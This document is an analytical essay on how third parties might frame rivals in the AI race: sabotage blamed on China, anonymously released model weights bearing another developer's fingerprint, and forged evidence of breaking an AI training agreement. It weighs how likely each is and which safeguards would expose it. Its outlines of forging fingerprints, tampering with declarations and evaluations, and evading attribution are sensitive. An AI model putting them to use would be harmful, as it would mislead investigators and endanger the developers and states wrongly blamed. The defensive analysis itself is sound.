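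Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. If Americans blamed China for the sabotage, Russia would have delayed the leading project and escaped punishment. It might also turn two stronger powers against each other, as in a catalytic war.

Russia could do this without faking anything, because China would be the usual suspect. Delaney thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, so the chance of both is 42%. This suggests how strongly an American official might suspect China from the start, though it isn't the probability that China is guilty of any particular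 attack, which also depends on how often others attack.

The MIRI essay reports that in two tabletop exercises the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a race between the same two countries, and in the simplest version of the model both choose sabotage. Neither examines what happens when a third country joins in, because the RAND model has only two main actors and the MIRI essay sets third-party saboteurs aside.

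MAIM would make the suspicion stronger, because it deters only if each state makes its readiness to sabotage known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this leaves American officials 90% sure that China is guilty before they see any evidence. If they then find evidence that is three times as likely if someone else did it as if China did, they should still be 75% sure that China did it.

A third party that wants China punished has to make sure the damage isn't mistaken for a failed training run. It probably also has to plant Chinese tools or use Chinese servers.

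The evidence that could expose the third party depends on its method. Delaney gives the example of secretly hiring local criminals to cut cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. Police could catch them and trace the payments. If the third party used a cyberattack, American intelligence might have watched the preparations. China might hold the best evidence, since it would probably be spying on the same project, but it could hardly reveal it without admitting to the spying.

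The least certain part of the scenario is whether the United States would retaliate against China. According to the MIRI essay, sabotage would likely delay a project rather than defeat it, because developers can restore a version of the model saved before the damage. A government might repair the project and say nothing. It would have less freedom to do so if it had committed in advance to massive retaliation for such attacks, an option that Wildeford and Delaney mention and call risky. The commitment might deter China, but it would also let a framer achieve more with one convincing forgery.

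### Anonymous weights with another developer's fingerprint

Suppose an anonymous account publishes the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and tests find a well-known developer's fingerprint in it. A competitor would gain if regulators punished that developer. A hostile government could use the release to justify sanctions, and whoever really made the model dangerous would escape blame.

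The forger could train his own model to imitate the developer's answers, though in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues this often failed when the two models came from different families. He could avoid the problem by starting with a genuine model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a private American one if it wanted to. A stolen copy would have a genuine fingerprint. The forger would only have to mislead people about who released it, which he could do by staying anonymous.

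An imitation should be the easiest version to expose, because the accused developer could let a neutral expert compare the published weights with its own. Two models that merely give similar answers would have different weights. If the weights match because somebody stole them, the developer has to search its access records for traces of the theft, and it may not find any. If somebody retrained a public model, the developer can point out that anyone could have done it.

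A government probably wouldn't punish a developer for a release based on a fingerprint alone, because a match doesn't show who published the weights. It might still punish the developer for poor security, but then the accusation would be fair and the thief wouldn't need to deceive anyone.

The forger might not need a conviction, though. If the forgery comes to light, people may stop trusting fingerprints, and some forgers would like that. Let *p* be the probability that the frame succeeds, *V* the forger's gain if it does, and *W* his gain if it fails and discredits fingerprints. Doubt contributes more to his expected gain than conviction when

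(1 − p)W > pV, or W / V > p / (1 − p)

If the frame has a 20% chance of success, *W* only has to exceed a quarter of *V*. The formula assumes that every failed frame damages trust in fingerprints and that nobody traces the forger.

A competitor who wants to push one particular developer out of the market cares mostly about *V*. A developer who copies other people's models cares more about *W*, because he expects accusations himself, and one exposed forgery would help him dispute all of them. To clear its name, the framed developer may have to prove that others can copy its fingerprint, which would also help him. Delaney describes a similar use of doubt in sabotage, where China merely claims to have planted a hidden flaw in American models so that the United States stops trusting them for sensitive work.

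A forger seems more likely to raise doubt about fingerprint evidence than to secure a conviction, which would have to survive a comparison of the weights, the developer's own records and whatever intelligence agencies know. But there is already reason for some of that doubt. Researchers have published ways to forge several kinds of fingerprint, so experts should discount those kinds anyway, and a forgery that fools one test doesn't discredit a direct comparison of weights. A public scandal would mainly affect judges and officials who hadn't followed the research.

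### Planted evidence of a broken agreement

An agreement to limit AI training would create a new way to frame a party, by faking evidence that it had violated the agreement. A rival that wanted to leave could use the apparent violation as an excuse, and an outsider could use it to break up the agreement. The punishment for a violation could be severe. The MIRI essay cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, wrote that signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

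*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate computers used for AI, check that known computers aren't being used for a large training run, and ensure that model evaluations are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks on workload declarations, in which a party states how it produced a model or an output. It also distinguishes undeclared uses of declared computers from undeclared computers, which might stand alone or be inside a known data centre.

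These checks are meant to catch a party that hides a violation, but a framer wants to make a compliant party fail one. The table shows how this applies to each kind of record. Its judgements are based on reasoning, since nobody seems to have tested them.

| What the verifier checks | What an outsider could fake | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared computers | Shipping papers, leaked plans or a tip about a secret site; fairly easy | An inspection that finds no chips, if the tip names a place |
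| Undeclared use of declared computers | Activity records, after breaking into the data centre or the monitoring system; hard | Power use, and other records that show no such run |
| Workload declarations | A small change that makes an honest declaration fail; moderate with access to the files | An untouched copy, or repeating part of the declared work |
| Evaluations | A different model or altered scores, so that a permitted model looks too capable; moderate with access | Repeating the evaluation on the right model |

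Tampering with an honest declaration is easier than inventing a convincing violation. A large training run uses many chips and a lot of electricity, so evidence of a fake run has to agree with several other records, while a altered declaration only has to conflict with one. The verifier would then know that something was wrong, but not that anybody had trained a forbidden model. That might be enough for a party that wants a reason to leave the agreement.

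A framer could also draw attention to something real instead of forging records. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The article also warns that states may spread false information to understate their own progress, whereas a framer would exaggerate someone else's.

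A party accused of breaking an AI agreement can do more to defend itself than one accused of sabotage, because it can let inspectors in. Inspections would reveal some of its secrets, but refusing them looks like guilt. Inspectors can clear a named building, but an accusation about a secret site is much harder to disprove. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* holds that completing all the checks it describes would support even claims that certain large-scale training did not take place. Thorough verification would therefore protect innocent parties as well as catch guilty ones.

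The main uncertainty is whether the other side would act before an inspection. Governments also haven't made such an agreement, so its rules for inspections and punishments are guesswork.

### The case that framing will be rare

A framer has to do everything an ordinary attacker does and also produce evidence against somebody else, which takes time and has to agree with evidence he may not know about. If the truth comes out, he has two enemies instead of one. Suppose he gains *G* from a successful frame and loses *L* if the victim discovers it. With a probability of discovery *q*, the frame is worth attempting only if

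q < G / (G + L)

If discovery is five times as bad as success is good, an attack is worth trying only if *q*, the chance of discovery, is below one in six. The attacker can't measure *q*, because he doesn't know whether one of his own people is spying for the victim or whether the victim is reading his messages. A cautious government might therefore not try, even if its chances were good.

Few states can both penetrate a leading AI project and imitate a particular rival while doing it, and this may become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, leaving states with only ballistic attacks to threaten. Missiles are much easier to trace than malware, but the paper considers relying on such threats dangerously unstable.

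Some attackers also want credit. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) recounts how Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of further targets. The attack shows that a country outside the race between the United States and China will strike data centres, but Iran was retaliating against the American and Israeli campaign and had no reason to hide its role.

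The argument about capability is the weakest of these. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies points out that criminal gangs have gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that even AI agents that can act alone only for short periods may make sophisticated attacks cheaper and harder to attribute. The other arguments are stronger, and deliberate framing will probably be rare.

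### Planting nothing

Most of these arguments don't apply to an attacker who hides behind a suspect. He doesn't need to forge evidence or get access to the suspect's tools, and if the victim identifies him, he has to answer for the attack but not for framing another country. Secret intelligence can still reveal him, as it can any attacker.

A saboteur who wants to frame someone else needs a suspect whom people are ready to blame. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American arguments about AI. One theory attributed part of the opposition to new data centres to Chinese propaganda. People who already suspect China of stirring up that opposition would likely suspect it if a data centre caught fire.

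The same method works in the other two scenarios. Somebody who releases a dangerous model with nothing to identify its source can expect people to suspect developers known for publishing weights, many of them Chinese. Somebody who wants to wreck an agreement can point to a real stockpile of chips.

An attacker who only wants to escape blame can often hide behind the party the victim already suspects. Hiding is less useful for getting a rival punished, because existing suspicion alone may not bring retaliation. Deliberate framing could therefore stay rare even if victims often suspect the wrong party.

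### Which safeguards help in which scenario

With signed logs, a data centre's computers record what they do and sign each dated entry, so an outsider without the key can't add an entry for a training run later. Signed logs help most against planted violations. But an attacker who controls the computer may be able to make it sign false entries, as Horshack did with his Nikon camera, and a guilty operator can run a secret project on computers that keep no log.

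When independent parties each hold evidence, a forger has to deceive all of them. The chip seller, the electricity supplier and the inspectors might all have records of the same data centre. As with forged marks, this helps only if the records were made separately. If all three parties copied their records from one server, the forger only has to tamper with that server.

Undisclosed marks are extra fingerprints that a developer keeps secret, after depositing a dated description of them with a trusted third party. A forger who imitates the developer's known fingerprint will probably miss them. The marks can't clear a developer if someone stole its model, because the stolen copy contains them too, but the developer could put a different mark in each copy to find out which one leaked. Revealing a mark publicly lets the next forger copy it, so the developer needs several.

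| Scenario | Signed logs | Independent evidence | Undisclosed marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage by a third party | May show when the tampering began, but not who did it | The best of the three, especially intelligence from several countries | Little use |
| Release with another's fingerprint | May reveal a theft | Helps if a neutral expert compares the weights | Expose imitations, but not stolen or retrained copies |
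| Planted violation | Protect declarations and activity records | Exposes a fake run that leaves no trace elsewhere | Help if the planted evidence is a model |

None of the three helps much against an attacker who plants no false evidence, because there is no forgery to find. The victim mainly needs time to investigate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States improve its ability to attribute attacks and, above all, make its infrastructure and society more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. A government whose AI projects can survive an attack has less need to retaliate before it knows who was responsible.

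Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden theirs in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But if China can sabotage an American project, Russia may be able to as well.
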